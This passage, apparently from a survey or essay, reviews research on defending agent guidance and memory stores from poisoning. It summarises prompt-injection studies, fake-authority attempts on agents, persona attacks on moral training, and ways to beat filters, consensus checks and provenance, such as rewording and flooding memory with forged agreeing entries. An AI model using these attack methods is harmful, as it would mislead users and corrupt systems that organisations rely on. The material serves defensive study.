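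OpenAI illustrates delegation with a shop's customer-service assistant. The developer gives the model a customer's saved preferences and tells it to use them for style only. The preferences include a particular closing phrase and an instruction to grant any shipping discount the customer requests. The correct response uses the phrase and refuses the discount. Limits like this would contain a good deal of tampering, since a planted preference could change only the assistant's style. They don't help with the airline's policy store. That store is meant to supply refund rules, so any delegation broad enough to make it useful also covers a false refund rule.

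Users can also delegate without saying so. Someone who asks a coding agent to add a feature normally expects it to follow the project's AGENTS.md file, and OpenAI wants the model to do so even though the file arrives as tool output. The model should ignore instructions unrelated to the task, follow those that are clearly intended and low-risk, and ask when following one could cause serious side effects. It should also consider the source, trusting an AGENTS.md file in the working folder more than a stray file among the downloads, and a random web page not at all. This is sensible, but an insider or a supplier may be able to put text in the places the model has most reason to trust. The spec describes intended behaviour, and OpenAI acknowledges that its production models don't yet fully match it.

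### Whether models keep track of sources

A ranking of sources works only if the model keeps track of which text came from where. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that models often lose track. In a model's context, tags mark each stretch of text as coming from the system, the user, a tool and so on. The researchers trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to recognise the effect of each tag. They wrapped the same neutral web text in every kind of tag, so a probe couldn't rely on content or style. For each token $t$ (a word or part of one) with internal state $h_t$, the probe estimates how strongly the model represents it as the user's words:

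$$\text{Userness}(t) = P(\text{user} \mid h_t)$$

Ye and colleagues then put text written in the style of a user inside tool tags, as happens when a web page contains a hidden command. Userness stayed between 76% and 88% across four open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. It would have fallen to about zero if the tags had determined it.

Plain statements about who is speaking also had an effect. The researchers framed one command, to send a private file to an outsider, in 212 ways, some of which claimed that it came from the user. They hid the command in web pages and asked an agent to summarise the pages. Over 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded 2% of the time in the group with the lowest Userness and 70% of the time in the group with the highest. The attacker needed only to control text on a page the agent would read.

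The same confusion can weaken genuine guidance. Later parts of a system prompt registered less strongly as system text, and adding more system tags didn't help. Ye and colleagues suggest that this explains the known tendency of long system prompts to lose priority. If this holds generally, rules near the end of a long policy may carry less weight than the policy's owner intended.

Ye and colleagues argue that models resist injections mainly by recognising attack patterns from their training. That would explain why models with near-perfect benchmark scores still fail against human testers who keep adapting their attacks. Newer models are improving, and TechRepublic reports that OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 showed better resistance to direct prompt injection. But a false refund rule may not match any known attack pattern, because it doesn't order the model to do something like leak a file.

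A model that tracked sources perfectly could tell text on a web page from text in the guidance store, which would stop many attacks by outsiders. But it couldn't tell a genuine entry in the store from a planted one, because both arrive through the same channel, under the same tag and possibly in the same style. To tell them apart, it would need information about each entry's origin that an attacker couldn't forge.

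### Warning labels

An easy way to give the model some of that information is to add a label, a sentence above the stored text that gives its source or warns that it may be wrong. *Your agent's memory is a software supply chain*, an August 2026 post from the Agentic AI Foundation, reports that telling an agent that a different agent had written the stored text cut the rate of one kind of contamination from 88.8% to 33.3%.

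The post credits the figures to Shub Argha of the software company Arcade.dev and advertises the talk in which they appear. Argha's abstract for the talk, *Trustworthy Context Is Untrusted By Default*, is the nearest thing to a primary source. It refers to "controlled testing" but doesn't name the model, give the number of trials or define contamination. Argha also acknowledges that other classes of attack remain unmitigated. The figures are therefore a vendor's report that a label helped in one unspecified setting, which is too weak a basis for estimating how well labels work in general. Even if the figures are accurate, the contamination rate with the label was still one in three, and the Agentic AI Foundation itself calls the warning "a terrible security boundary".

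The better-documented evidence is less encouraging. In MPBench, much of the hostile text was labeled as untrusted, but the HERMES agent still saved about two-thirds of all the planted instructions.

A label can also make the model ignore genuine guidance. What the owner of a guidance store needs is a large gap between two rates:

$$\text{gap} = P(\text{follow} \mid \text{genuine entry}) - P(\text{follow} \mid \text{planted entry})$$

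Putting the same label above every entry may reduce the agent's use of genuine guidance as well as planted guidance. If Argha's warning had also reduced the agent's use of correct context from 88.8% to 33.3%, the agent would have been no better at telling correct context from planted context. The abstract gives no figure for correct context. Argha's full design also records who wrote each entry and when, which at least gives the model a basis for treating entries differently.

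### False authority and the editable constitution

The study by Shapira and colleagues included several agents. One of them, Ash, adopted a constitution that an outsider could edit. In another case, an agent rejected every false claim of authority it met. A researcher who wasn't its owner tried to make it spread malicious instructions to other agents and reveal restricted technical information. The researcher disguised the instructions as an encoded system broadcast, put them in an image, typed fake commands to switch off the safety filters, and added fake tags to claim administrator rights. The agent decoded the broadcast, identified it as an attempt to extract data, and refused. It also rejected more than 14 variations on the fake tags, replying that such tags grant no authority.

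These two cases don't show that agents can recognise false authority in general. The rejected messages contained requests that safety training covers, so the agent might have refused them no matter who sent them. Shapira and colleagues similarly suggest that the agent responded to the meaning of the requests rather than to their formatting or claimed authority. The constitution, by contrast, began as a proposal for running a chat server. Ash helped to write it, and the harmful "holidays" came later. The study also used two different underlying models, which may have affected the results. A false refund rule resembles the constitution more than the fake broadcast, since nothing about it looks like an attack.

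The study also describes two agents that reached the right conclusion through bad reasoning. A researcher emailed them, claiming to be their owner and saying that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. Both agents rejected the story, but they verified the owner's identity through the supposedly compromised Discord account and then treated each other's agreement as further confirmation. If the story had been true, the impostor would have passed the check. A model that checks a doubtful policy against other entries in the same guidance store risks the same error, because whoever altered one entry may have altered the others.

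### Trained values as a backstop

A model that can't tell who wrote a rule may still refuse to act on a bad one because of its training. Singh (*Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, 2026) tested how well moral training survives instructions to abandon it. The training used the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a repeated game in which each player can gain by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. One version rewarded moral actions, and another rewarded moral reasoning as scored by a separate model.

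Singh then used the system message to give the model a persona that urged it to set ethics aside. The five personas ranged from a blunt override to a role as a fictional character. Singh names retrieved text as one realistic route for such instructions, but the system message has more influence on the model, so the results are closer to a worst case.

Each model chose among four actions in each of 30 stories. Singh had scored the actions for harm, deception, manipulation, selfishness and fairness, with higher totals meaning less ethical choices. The main measure is the average rise in a model's score under attack:

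$$\bar{\Delta} = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{a=1}^{5}(s_a - s_0)$$

Here $s_a$ is the score under attack $a$ and $s_0$ is the score with no attack. The table gives $\bar{\Delta}$ with 95% confidence intervals. A smaller $\bar{\Delta}$ means the model was more robust to the attacks.

| Model | No moral training | Rewarded for actions | Rewarded for reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B | 0.162 ± 0.065 | 0.032 ± 0.040 | 0.031 ± 0.037 |
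| Gemma-2-9B | 0.180 ± 0.066 | 0.046 ± 0.056 | 0.061 ± 0.053 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.046 ± 0.077 | 0.043 ± 0.057 | 0.027 ± 0.054 |

Only the largest model gives a clear result. Its interval without moral training starts at 0.097, above the top of both intervals with training. For Gemma-2-9B, the interval for reasoning rewards just touches the interval without moral training, at 0.114. For Llama, all the intervals overlap heavily, so the test can't show whether training helped.

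Singh repeated the test on Gemma-2-27B with 205 stories and five random seeds, this time including personas in a quarter of the training episodes. The average rise was 0.175 without moral training and 0.030 with reasoning rewards, and the intervals around these averages were narrow and far apart. A control model trained with the same personas but random rewards had a rise of 0.168, almost as high as without moral training. The moral content of the reward therefore seems to matter, rather than exposure to the attacks.

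The protection was incomplete, since the trained model's score still rose from 0.045 to 0.167 under one named fictional character. In the first experiment, moral training also cut the large model's accuracy on a standard set of moral judgments from 78.0% to 66.5%. Singh also tried putting a safety instruction before the persona, which helped little on the large model and made results worse in most conditions on the two smaller ones. Safety principles in AGENTS.md helped Claude Sonnet 4.5 more in Wang and colleagues' tests, so how much competing guidance helps seems to depend on the model and the attack.

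All of Singh's personas openly reject morality, so these results don't extend to a planted rule about refunds or approvals, which doesn't have to ask for anything immoral.

### Harmless documents can weaken refusals

Retrieval can weaken that backstop even when nobody has tampered with the text. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) tested eleven models on 5,592 harmful questions, with and without five paragraphs retrieved from Wikipedia. Eight of the models became markedly less safe with retrieval. Llama-3-8B's share of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%.

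Harmful documents explain only a small part of this, because about 95% of the retrieved sets contained no harmful answer. With those harmless sets alone, Llama-3-8B's rate was still 7.9%. GPT-4o's rate rose from 3.6% to 11.4%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rose only from 0.3% to 0.7%. Some models used harmless information in harmful ways, for example by turning an article about police GPS trackers into advice on evading pursuit. Others added harmful details from their own training, even though they were told to use only the documents. An and colleagues suspect that summarising sources is too unlike the situations in which the models were trained to refuse.

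These are older models, and a newer partial replication found a less consistent effect. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, tested five open models on 346 harmful questions. Each model answered with no documents, with a document containing the harmful answer, with documents on the same topic that lacked the answer, and with random harmless documents. Every model was least safe when given the harmful answer and safest with random documents, so extra text alone isn't the cause. Harmless documents on the same topic made Qwen-2.5-7B less safe and Phi-4 slightly less safe. The other three models gave unsafe answers at or below roughly their usual rates.

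Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, found a broader effect with web pages. They paired 320 harmful requests with 1,405 real pages, some supporting the harmful act and others opposing it, and tested eight open models. Even pages that warned against the act raised harmful compliance by an average of 25% over no retrieval. They summarise the rise in harmfulness, on a scale from 1 to 5, as:

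$$\Delta H = \alpha + \beta B + \gamma \tilde{s}$$

$\alpha$ is the rise that comes with any relevant page, even one that opposes the act. $B$ is 1 if the model fetches the page and answers in the same step, and 0 otherwise. $\tilde{s}$ runs from 0 for a page that opposes the act to 1 for one that enables it. The average harmfulness score was 2.66 when the model fetched and answered in the same step and 2.44 when it fetched the page first and received the harmful request afterwards, so $\beta$ is about 0.2.

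The two 2026 studies tested three of the same models but scored them differently. Nawal and colleagues' scale counts partial compliance, which a simple safe-or-unsafe label can miss. This may explain some of the difference in results.

None of these documents reached the model as guidance. Models became safer when Luo and colleagues gave them retrieved text as guidelines, and when Halloran gave it to them as contrasting examples to follow and avoid. But ordinary retrieval, without the contrast, made two of Halloran's models refuse less often. An owner who stores a warning about a dangerous subject therefore can't assume that retrieving it will make the system more careful. The effect probably depends on whether the system presents the warning as a rule to follow or as background information.

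## Can filtering and voting remove poisoned entries?

If the model can't tell a planted rule from a genuine one, the owner can try to remove planted entries before the model uses them. Filtering removes entries whose text looks suspicious, while voting compares entries and discounts any that disagree with the rest. Xu and colleagues explain that filtering often assumes that planted text looks abnormal or lacks support, and that voting assumes that the attacker controls only a minority of the entries. Both assumptions suit the standard attacks on factual questions fairly well, but are a poor fit for a single false rule in a policy store.

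### Screening text before storing it

Few researchers have worked on checking entries as they enter the store, though that is the obvious time to do it. Xu and colleagues classify four defences as acting mainly on the store, and none of them judges new text by its content. Two record where evidence came from, and two trace bad answers back to stored text.

In *SAFE-Mem*, Li, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested several content filters on attacks from Dash and colleagues' MPBench. Only one, a component of the DRIFT system that isolates injected instructions, reduced what reached the agent's memory. It lowered the share of attacks that got their text into memory from 80.4% to 50.2% with GPT-4o-mini, and from 21.9% to 17.9% with the newer GPT-5.6-terra. The agent's later answers improved less. GPT-4o-mini still relied on planted memories in 40.4% of cases, compared with 49.8% without the filter.

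A filter of this kind isolates instructions, but a false rule such as "Refunds cover voluntary cancellations" contains none. *MemLineage* (2026) adds that when an agent summarises a hostile page, the stored entry is an authentic summary in the agent's own words. Without a record of its origin, the entry looks the same as a summary of a legitimate page.

Noor and Jiang's addition to SED, a check for overly broad rules, worked better, probably because it tested each proposed rule on legitimate requests instead of judging the wording. An airline could test a new refund rule against past decisions in the same way, but nobody seems to have measured how many planted rules this would catch.

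### Filtering what the system retrieves

Most content filters work later, on the texts the system has fetched for a request. In *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues propose FilterRAG, which looks for texts with a high proportion of words from the question and its answer. Planted text tends to have this property because it has to resemble the question and push a particular answer.

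For each retrieved text $d$, a small language model answers the question $q$ from that text alone, giving an answer $a$. FilterRAG then calculates:

$$\text{density}(d) = \frac{\sum_{w \in (q \oplus a) \cap d} \text{Freq}(w, d)}{\text{UniqueWords}(d)}$$

FilterRAG scores a text by counting how often its words match the question or answer, including words with similar meanings, and dividing that count by the number of different words in the text. It discards any text that scores 0.2 or more. For example, it would discard a text with 15 matches and 50 different words, which scores 0.3.

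On MS-MARCO questions with GPT-4, the filter cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 82.4% to 9.0%. Accuracy was 84.0%, close to the 85.1% without poisoning. These results depended heavily on the threshold. At 0.1, the filter removed so much genuine text that accuracy fell to 62.4%, while at 0.3 the attack succeeded 20% of the time. A second version, ML-FilterRAG, replaces the hand-set threshold with a classifier trained on this score and several other statistics, and its results were similar.

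The test was narrow. Edemacu and colleagues arranged for the system to retrieve two planted and two genuine texts each time, then kept up to two of the four. They tried only one attack, PoisonedRAG, and no attacker knew about the filter.

FilterRAG might also discard genuine rules, though this is an inference. A good refund rule is short and uses the same words as refund requests and their answers, so it could easily score above 0.2.

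Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, combine three checks in a defence released in September 2026:

- The clustering check encodes the retrieved texts with a different encoder from the one used for retrieval, sorts them into three groups by similarity, and keeps the largest group.
- The overlap check discards any text whose opening words largely repeat the question, as PoisonedRAG's standard texts do.
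- The consistency check asks a model to answer the question without any documents, then discards texts that strongly contradict that answer. If the model isn't confident, the text stays.

With 50 retrieved texts per question, the default version cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 67% to 3% on Natural Questions, from 87% to 14% on HotpotQA and from 64% to 4% on MS-MARCO. Most of the reduction came from the overlap check, which alone cut the rate on Natural Questions to 4%.

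The overlap check is easy to get around. When Munir and colleagues tested an attacker who knew that TRIS was in use and reworded the planted texts, the check caught almost nothing, and 32% of attacks on Natural Questions got past the first two checks. Running the consistency check on every question reduced this to 15%, but added 16 to 19 seconds per question. Munir and colleagues also describe two stronger attackers, one who also knows the second encoder and one who knows every setting, but they haven't tested either.

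All three checks would probably work less well on rules than on facts. The consistency check relies on what the model already knows, which rarely includes an organisation's own rules. In a small test with ten questions about events after the model's training, the check abstained every time. The overlap check could remove a genuine policy entry that opens with a customer's question, as FAQ entries do.

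The clustering check can remove genuine texts along with poisoned ones. In the test with reworded attacks, it removed about 17 of the 50 texts per question on Natural Questions. The attacker had planted only five, so at least 12 were genuine. This does little harm when dozens of web pages state the same fact, but in a policy store one of the 12 might be the only entry that covers the customer's situation. Clustering also needs many texts. When the system retrieved only five, attacks succeeded 85% to 93% of the time. Systems that retrieve guidance often use about that many. Luo and colleagues' system uses six guidelines, and SED uses the three closest policies.

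### Answering from each passage separately

Voting works without anyone having to decide which texts look suspicious. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced RobustRAG, which has the model answer from each retrieved passage separately and then combines the answers. A planted passage can corrupt the answer drawn from it but can't affect how the model reads the others.

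The simplest way to combine the answers is a majority vote. Suppose the leading answer has $n_1$ votes, the runner-up has $n_2$, and an attacker can replace at most $m$ passages. Each replacement can take one vote from the leader and give one to the runner-up, so the leader is safe if:

$$n_1 - m > n_2 + m \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad n_1 - n_2 > 2m$$

If the vote across ten passages is 8 to 2, an attacker who replaces two passages can narrow it to 6 to 4 at most, so the majority answer still wins no matter what the attacker writes. Replacing three can produce a 5 to 5 tie.

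Xiang and colleagues mainly consider an attacker who adds passages instead of replacing chosen ones. If the system always retrieves $k$ passages, $m$ new ones push out the $m$ lowest-ranked genuine ones. Their certificate for majority voting therefore counts only the votes of the remaining $k - m$ genuine passages and requires a lead of more than $m$ among them. In the earlier 8-to-2 vote, three added passages would push out three genuine ones. If those three all supported the leader, the remaining vote is 5 to 2 and the certificate fails. If one of them supported the runner-up, the remaining vote is 6 to 1, and the leader still wins 6 to 4 even if all three added passages support the runner-up. For an attacker who can replace any passages, Xiang and colleagues check every possible set of $m$ passages and take the worst result.

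### Combining answers written in free text

Majority voting works for multiple-choice questions but poorly when the model writes freely, because "a full refund" and "all your money back" would count as different answers. RobustRAG has two methods for these cases.

The keyword method extracts the distinct keywords from each answer and counts how many answers contain each one. It keeps the keywords that appear in enough answers, then asks the model to respond using only those words, without seeing the passages. For short answers, the required count is:

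$$\mu = \min(0.2\,n,\ 3)$$

Here $n$ is the number of passages that produced an answer other than "I don't know". With ten answers, a keyword must appear in at least two, so one planted passage can't introduce a word of its own. To certify a result, Xiang and colleagues work out which keywords will be kept whatever the attacker does, which can never be kept, and which the attacker could cause to be either kept or dropped. They generate a response for every combination of the words in that last group and record the worst score. If the group has more than 15 words, they count the certification as a failure.

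The decoding method combines the answers as the model writes. At each step, the model predicts the next token from each passage separately, and RobustRAG adds up the probabilities. If the top token leads the second by more than a set margin $\eta$, RobustRAG uses it. Otherwise, it uses the token the model would choose with no passages. A probability can't exceed 1, so $m$ planted passages can change the gap between two tokens by at most $m$. RobustRAG is therefore certain to use a token that leads by more than $\eta + m$ among the remaining genuine passages.

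The table shows results for Mistral-7B with ten retrieved passages. "Guaranteed accuracy" is the share of questions the system is certain to answer correctly whatever an attacker puts into one added passage, even if the attacker knows everything about the defence.

| Questions | Method | Accuracy without an attack | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, multiple choice | Majority vote | 81% | 71% |
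| RealtimeQA, short answers | Keywords | 71% | 38% |
| RealtimeQA, short answers | Decoding | 62% | 37% |
| Natural Questions, short answers | Keywords | 61% | 26% |
| Natural Questions, short answers | Decoding | 62% | 29% |

For short answers, the guarantee covers only about half of the questions the system normally gets right. Guaranteed accuracy fell to zero when the attacker controlled five of the ten passages. In practice, the system often does better than the guarantee. The PoisonedRAG attack succeeded on 80% of the short-answer RealtimeQA questions with no defence, 15% with the keyword method and 11% with the decoding method.

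This is the strongest result here against an attacker who knows the defence, because it rests on a proof rather than on the strength of the tested attacks. Xu and colleagues found that few other defences have been tested against such an attacker. But calculating a certificate requires genuine passages and the correct answer, so an operator can calculate one for a set of test questions but can't use the same method to check a live answer.

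Answering from separate passages also has a drawback when the answer depends on several of them. Xiang and colleagues tested only questions that one passage could answer. Munir and colleagues tried a simplified version of RobustRAG on HotpotQA, whose questions require linking facts. Its accuracy was 5% in a test of 100 questions, but in a later test of 30 it was 53% with the same setting and 67% with a better one. They couldn't explain the difference between the two tests.

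The same problem would probably affect rules with exceptions. If one entry forbids refunds after 24 hours and another exempts insured customers, the model needs to read them together.

### Consensus among an agent's memories

A-MemGuard applies a similar idea to the memories that agents write for themselves. According to *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026), it retrieves related memories, compares the independent lines of reasoning they lead to, and treats disagreement as a sign of tampering. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) explains that A-MemGuard scores each memory by how far its reasoning diverges from the others' and filters out those that depart from the consensus. It then stores what went wrong as a "lesson" in a separate memory, which the agent can consult before later actions.

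Published figures for how well this works differ widely. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) reports that A-MemGuard stops more than 95% of attacks. That figure is second-hand, and the survey credits the method to different authors than Li and colleagues do. Li and colleagues measured a much smaller effect, although they were comparing A-MemGuard with a defence they had designed. The table shows how often the agent's answers relied on a planted memory in 2,999 MPBench attacks. RandEC is a classifier-based defence, and the sanitiser is a language model that cleans memory content.

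| Defence | GPT-5.6-terra | GPT-4o-mini | Claude Haiku 5.5 | Qwen3.8-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 49.8% | 10.9% | 41.1% |
| A-MemGuard | 13.1% | 41.0% | 7.1% | 18.7% |
| DRIFT's isolator | 25.1% | 40.4% | 10.6% | 26.5% |
| RandEC | 21.8% | 27.3% | 10.6% | 28.5% |
| Sanitiser | 24.2% | 48.2% | 10.5% | 32.8% |

These results are the most relevant to value guidance because many of the planted memories were preferences or policies. A-MemGuard did best on three of the four models and roughly halved the rate on two of them. It also made the agents worse at remembering. Their accuracy on questions about long, untampered conversations fell from 50.2% to 38.1% with GPT-5.6-terra and from 50.4% to 19.7% with Claude Haiku 5.5.

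In another test, AI assistants for doctors shared a memory of examples showing how to look up patient records, and a hostile user planted misleading ones. A-MemGuard reduced the attack's success rate from 66.7% to 26.7%, but it also removed 39.3% of the memories retrieved for honest questions.

An attacker who knows the defence relies on consensus can try to create a false one. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) reports that A-MemGuard fails when an attacker floods the store with forged entries that agree with one another. Li and colleagues found some support for this in tests with GPT-4o-mini, where attacks against A-MemGuard succeeded 36.0% of the time with three reworded copies of the planted text and 68.1% of the time with five.

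But even with no defence, the attacks with five copies succeeded more often, 76.5% of the time compared with 45.1%. A-MemGuard lowered the rate by eight or nine percentage points in both cases, so the extra copies may simply have made the attack more persuasive. With GPT-5.6-terra, A-MemGuard still cut the success rate of the five-copy attacks from 36.7% to 14.2%.

The method has the opposite problem when only one memory is relevant. Pan and colleagues adapted A-MemGuard for their own benchmark and found that consensus is meaningless for a single record. Their version skips the consensus check in that case, so the record goes through unexamined.

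### Tracing a bad answer to its source

If a planted entry gets past these checks, the owner may still find it from its effects. RAGForensics, one of the tracing tools that Xu and colleagues list, starts with an answer that someone has reported as wrong and uses a language model to look for the passages that caused it.

In June 2026, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, proposed a method called TRACE that doesn't need a report. It measures how strongly each token in a retrieved document influences the model to begin an answer. For a token with embedding $x_i$ and a fixed opening phrase $y$, such as "Yes, the answer is:", the influence is:

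$$\text{Influence}(x_i) = \lVert \nabla_{x_i} \log P_\theta(y \mid x_{1:n}) \rVert_2$$

This is how much the log-probability of $y$ changes for a small change in the token's embedding. TRACE takes the five most influential tokens in each document, leaving out punctuation, very common words and words from the question. If the same word or phrase turns up in enough documents, TRACE repeats the measurement with that word or phrase in place of $y$. It raises an alarm if influential words again recur across documents. The owner needs access to the model's internals to calculate these gradients, so TRACE can't be used with models available only through a company's interface.

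Chen and colleagues tested TRACE on PoisonedRAG, with five planted documents per question. At a balanced setting, it detected 88% of poisoned document sets, averaged over three models, and raised false alarms on 13% of clean ones. It also identified at least part of the attacker's chosen answer about 81% of the time. At a more sensitive setting, it matched or beat RAGForensics in every comparison and took about 1 second per question with Llama-3.1-8B, versus 9 for RAGForensics.

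A false-alarm rate of 13% is high for routine use. If one request in 1,000 involved poisoned documents, TRACE would raise about 130 false alarms and at most one true alarm per 1,000 requests. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend it as a screen before a more careful check.

TRACE is a poor match for a policy store because it looks for several documents that support the same answer. Its false-alarm rate rose to 39% on 17 sets of genuine documents, each chosen because at least three documents in the set supported the correct answer. Well-kept policies should agree with one another, so they might set off many false alarms. TRACE also has not been shown to detect a single altered refund rule. RAGForensics could in principle trace the altered rule, but only after someone noticed a wrong refund.

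### Why voting suits rules badly

Researchers have tested RobustRAG, FilterRAG, TRIS and TRACE on factual questions, not on stores of norms, so the argument here is an inference from how voting works. Voting relies on unpoisoned passages mostly agreeing. That is reasonable for a fact that appears on many web pages, but an organisation may write down a legitimate exception only once, and voting could then discard it.

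Suppose a customer cancels a flight because of a death in the family, and the airline's system retrieves ten entries. Nine state the general rule that voluntary cancellations get no refund, and one allows refunds for bereavement. If the model answers from each entry separately, the vote is 9 to 1 against a refund. With a lead of 8, the result would stay the same even if an attacker replaced three entries, so the guarantee applies to a wrong answer.

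RobustRAG lets the model answer "I don't know" when a passage isn't relevant, which might help. If the model abstained on the nine general entries, the exception would win by 1 to 0. But a planted exception would win the same way, since replacing one passage can overturn a one-vote lead. The keyword method has the same weakness. When five or fewer passages produce an answer, the required count falls to 1 or less, so words from a single planted passage can enter the response.

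Xiang and colleagues don't try to protect questions for which malicious passages outnumber the useful genuine ones, because even a person couldn't answer reliably from such passages alone. A rule with only one entry is close to that limit, since two malicious entries would outnumber it.

The owner could store each rule several times in different words so that the genuine version has more votes. This would help against an outsider who can add only one entry. It would do little against someone who can add many, and nothing against an insider who changes the policy document that all the copies come from. Voting on individual lines can't protect a file such as SOUL.md either, because each line usually states a different rule.

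Filters and votes are still worth using on the open parts of a system, such as web pages that an agent reads for facts, where attackers often plant several similar texts. In a store of rules, a lone entry that disagrees with the rest could be an attack or a legitimate exception, so filters and votes may be more useful for choosing which entries a person should review than for deleting entries automatically. Xu and colleagues recommend that future defences look at where an entry came from, how it affects answers across many requests, or how much it influences the output, instead of whether its text looks abnormal.

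## Can provenance records and access controls protect the store?

Filters and votes rely on an entry's text. An owner can instead control who may write to the store and keep a record of each entry's origin and history, known as its provenance. Software can then check who approved a refund rule. If the record is correct, this check is far more reliable than judging whether the rule looks genuine.

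### What each control proves

Restricting write access, the simplest control, limits who could have made an edit but does not show whether the edit was right. Review requires a second person to approve each change before it takes effect, but people can bypass it unless the software enforces it. Someone bypassed xAI's review process for Grok's prompt.

Version pinning ties a system to one exact version of a file, so a supplier's later changes don't reach the system until someone chooses to update. Pinning doesn't cover web pages the file links to, and AIR changed its skill after review by editing such a page. The owner can prevent this by copying the linked text into the store and pinning the copy.

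A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a text. With a standard function such as SHA-256, changing one character produces a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to write a second text with the same hash. Comparing a rule's hash with one recorded earlier therefore shows whether the rule has changed. But an attacker who can edit both the rule and the recorded hash can make them match again.

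Digital signatures remove that weakness because the signer produces a signature with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. A valid signature on a refund rule shows that someone holding the private key approved exactly that text. It doesn't show that the rule is wise, current or complete. If the airline signed a generous policy in 2024 and replaced it in 2026, the old signature is still valid, and an attacker could put the old policy back without forging a signature. To prevent this, the owner can sign a version number along with the text and have the system reject older versions.

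Signatures on individual rules also can't reveal that a rule is missing, so the owner has to sign the full list to make omissions detectable. Unless the signature covers the vector or heading that the system uses to find a rule, someone can tamper with the index without changing the signed text.

An append-only log records every change, including deletions, so that nobody can rewrite the history unnoticed. Many such logs use a Merkle tree, in which the software hashes each entry, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one "root" hash remains. With four entries, the root is:

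$$\text{root} = H\big(H(h_1 \,\|\, h_2) \,\|\, H(h_3 \,\|\, h_4)\big)$$

Here $H$ is the hash function, $h_i$ is the hash of entry $i$, and $\|$ means joining two hashes end to end. Changing any entry changes the root, so anyone who kept an earlier root can detect the change. Proving that an entry is in a log of 256 takes only eight other hashes. The log proves which entries were in the store and in what order they arrived, but it doesn't stop anyone from adding a bad rule.

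### Tracking what an agent's notes came from

These controls work best when people write the store. When an agent writes its own memory, the agent's signature is genuine even if the note summarises a hostile web page. *MemLineage* (May 2026) describes a system of the same name meant to solve this by recording what each note came from.

Each entry carries the writer's identity, a timestamp, a trust level, hashes of its source and context, and a list of the earlier entries, or "parents", that the agent had in view when writing it. The writer signs these fields, and the system adds the entry to a Merkle log. To delete an entry, the system adds a deletion marker to the log and keeps the original record, so an attacker can't remove a rule without leaving evidence.

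Trust levels run from 0 for trusted content to 3 for external content, so a higher number is less safe. A new entry $c$ gets its level from its parents:

$$\text{trust}(c) = \max_{p \in P_c} \mathbf{1}[w(p,c) > \tau] \cdot \text{trust}(p)$$

$P_c$ is the set of parents, $w(p,c)$ is an estimate from 0 to 1 of how much parent $p$ influenced the new entry, and $\tau$ is a threshold. The bracket equals 1 if the influence is above the threshold and 0 otherwise. Suppose an agent writes a note on refunds using a staff memo with level 0 and influence 0.9, and a web page with level 3 and influence 0.5. With a threshold of 0.3, the note gets level 3. If the web page's estimated influence were 0.2, the note would get level 0 and count as trusted.

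Before a sensitive action such as a payment, a gate checks the trust levels of the memories that influenced the action. Depending on its settings, the gate can refuse the action, ask the user, remove the untrusted text and let the agent try again, or replace an attacker's value with one from a trusted source. The agent can still use the untrusted text to answer harmless questions.

In scripted tests without a live model, three kinds of attack all succeeded when there was no defence. Signatures and the log stopped only the attack whose planted entries came from an unregistered writer. In the other two, the text entered memory through a writer the system trusted, so its signature was valid. The full system stopped all three. In a small live test with an agent deliberately set up to trust tool output, all six attacks succeeded with signatures alone, and none succeeded with the full system.

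The weak point is the estimate of influence, because the system trusts any entry that has no parent above the threshold. Estimates can also shrink as an agent summarises its own summaries. If the first step scores 0.9 and each later step scores 70% of the one before, the fifth scores $0.9 \times 0.7^4 \approx 0.22$. This is below a threshold of 0.3, so the entry loses its warning. A stricter setting blocks sensitive actions based on memories with no recorded parent, but it also blocks an ordinary reminder that the user wrote directly.

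### Why origin has to be fixed at writing

Losing the warning in this way is a case of authority laundering. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, argues that a whole class of defences is open to it. Louck describes three ways it can happen:

- In self-summarisation, the agent rewrites outside text as its own note, and the link to the source is lost.
- In a trusted-tool echo, a tool that the system trusts returns text that an attacker supplied.
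- In manufactured corroboration, several planted items agree with one another and look like independent support.

Agents commonly write their own summaries to memory. In *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) had language models condense untrusted text into memories without asking them to track sources. In scenarios adapted from the AgentDojo benchmark, 96% to 100% of the hostile cases produced a memory that presented the outside text as something like the user's own history or an established procedure. With one small model, 99% of the memories had gained false authority but only 8% of the attacks succeeded, so counting successful attacks alone would have missed most of the problem.

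Louck calls a defence "malleable" if an attacker can use one of these steps to raise an entry's authority without real consent. If $D(x)$ is the authority that the defence gives entry $x$, and $t$ is a laundering step, a malleable defence has some case where:

$$D(t(x)) > D(x)$$

The theorem has three parts. A gate that relies on an entry's content, or on a derivation link that laundering can erase, will permit some action it should refuse. To prevent this, the system must permanently record each entry's origin when it writes the entry. Doing so is also sufficient if outside text can gain authority only through two independent trusted sources or the user's fresh approval of the specific action.

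These results assume that the system correctly records the channel through which each text arrived, and that the attacker cannot forge that record, break the cryptography or control the channel through which users give approval. The guarantee covers consequential actions, such as payments and changes to settings, but not biased answers. Louck checked every possible state of a small model with three memory slots, at most two sessions and a threshold of two trusted sources. The argument that extends the results to larger systems is partly machine-checked and partly worked out by hand.

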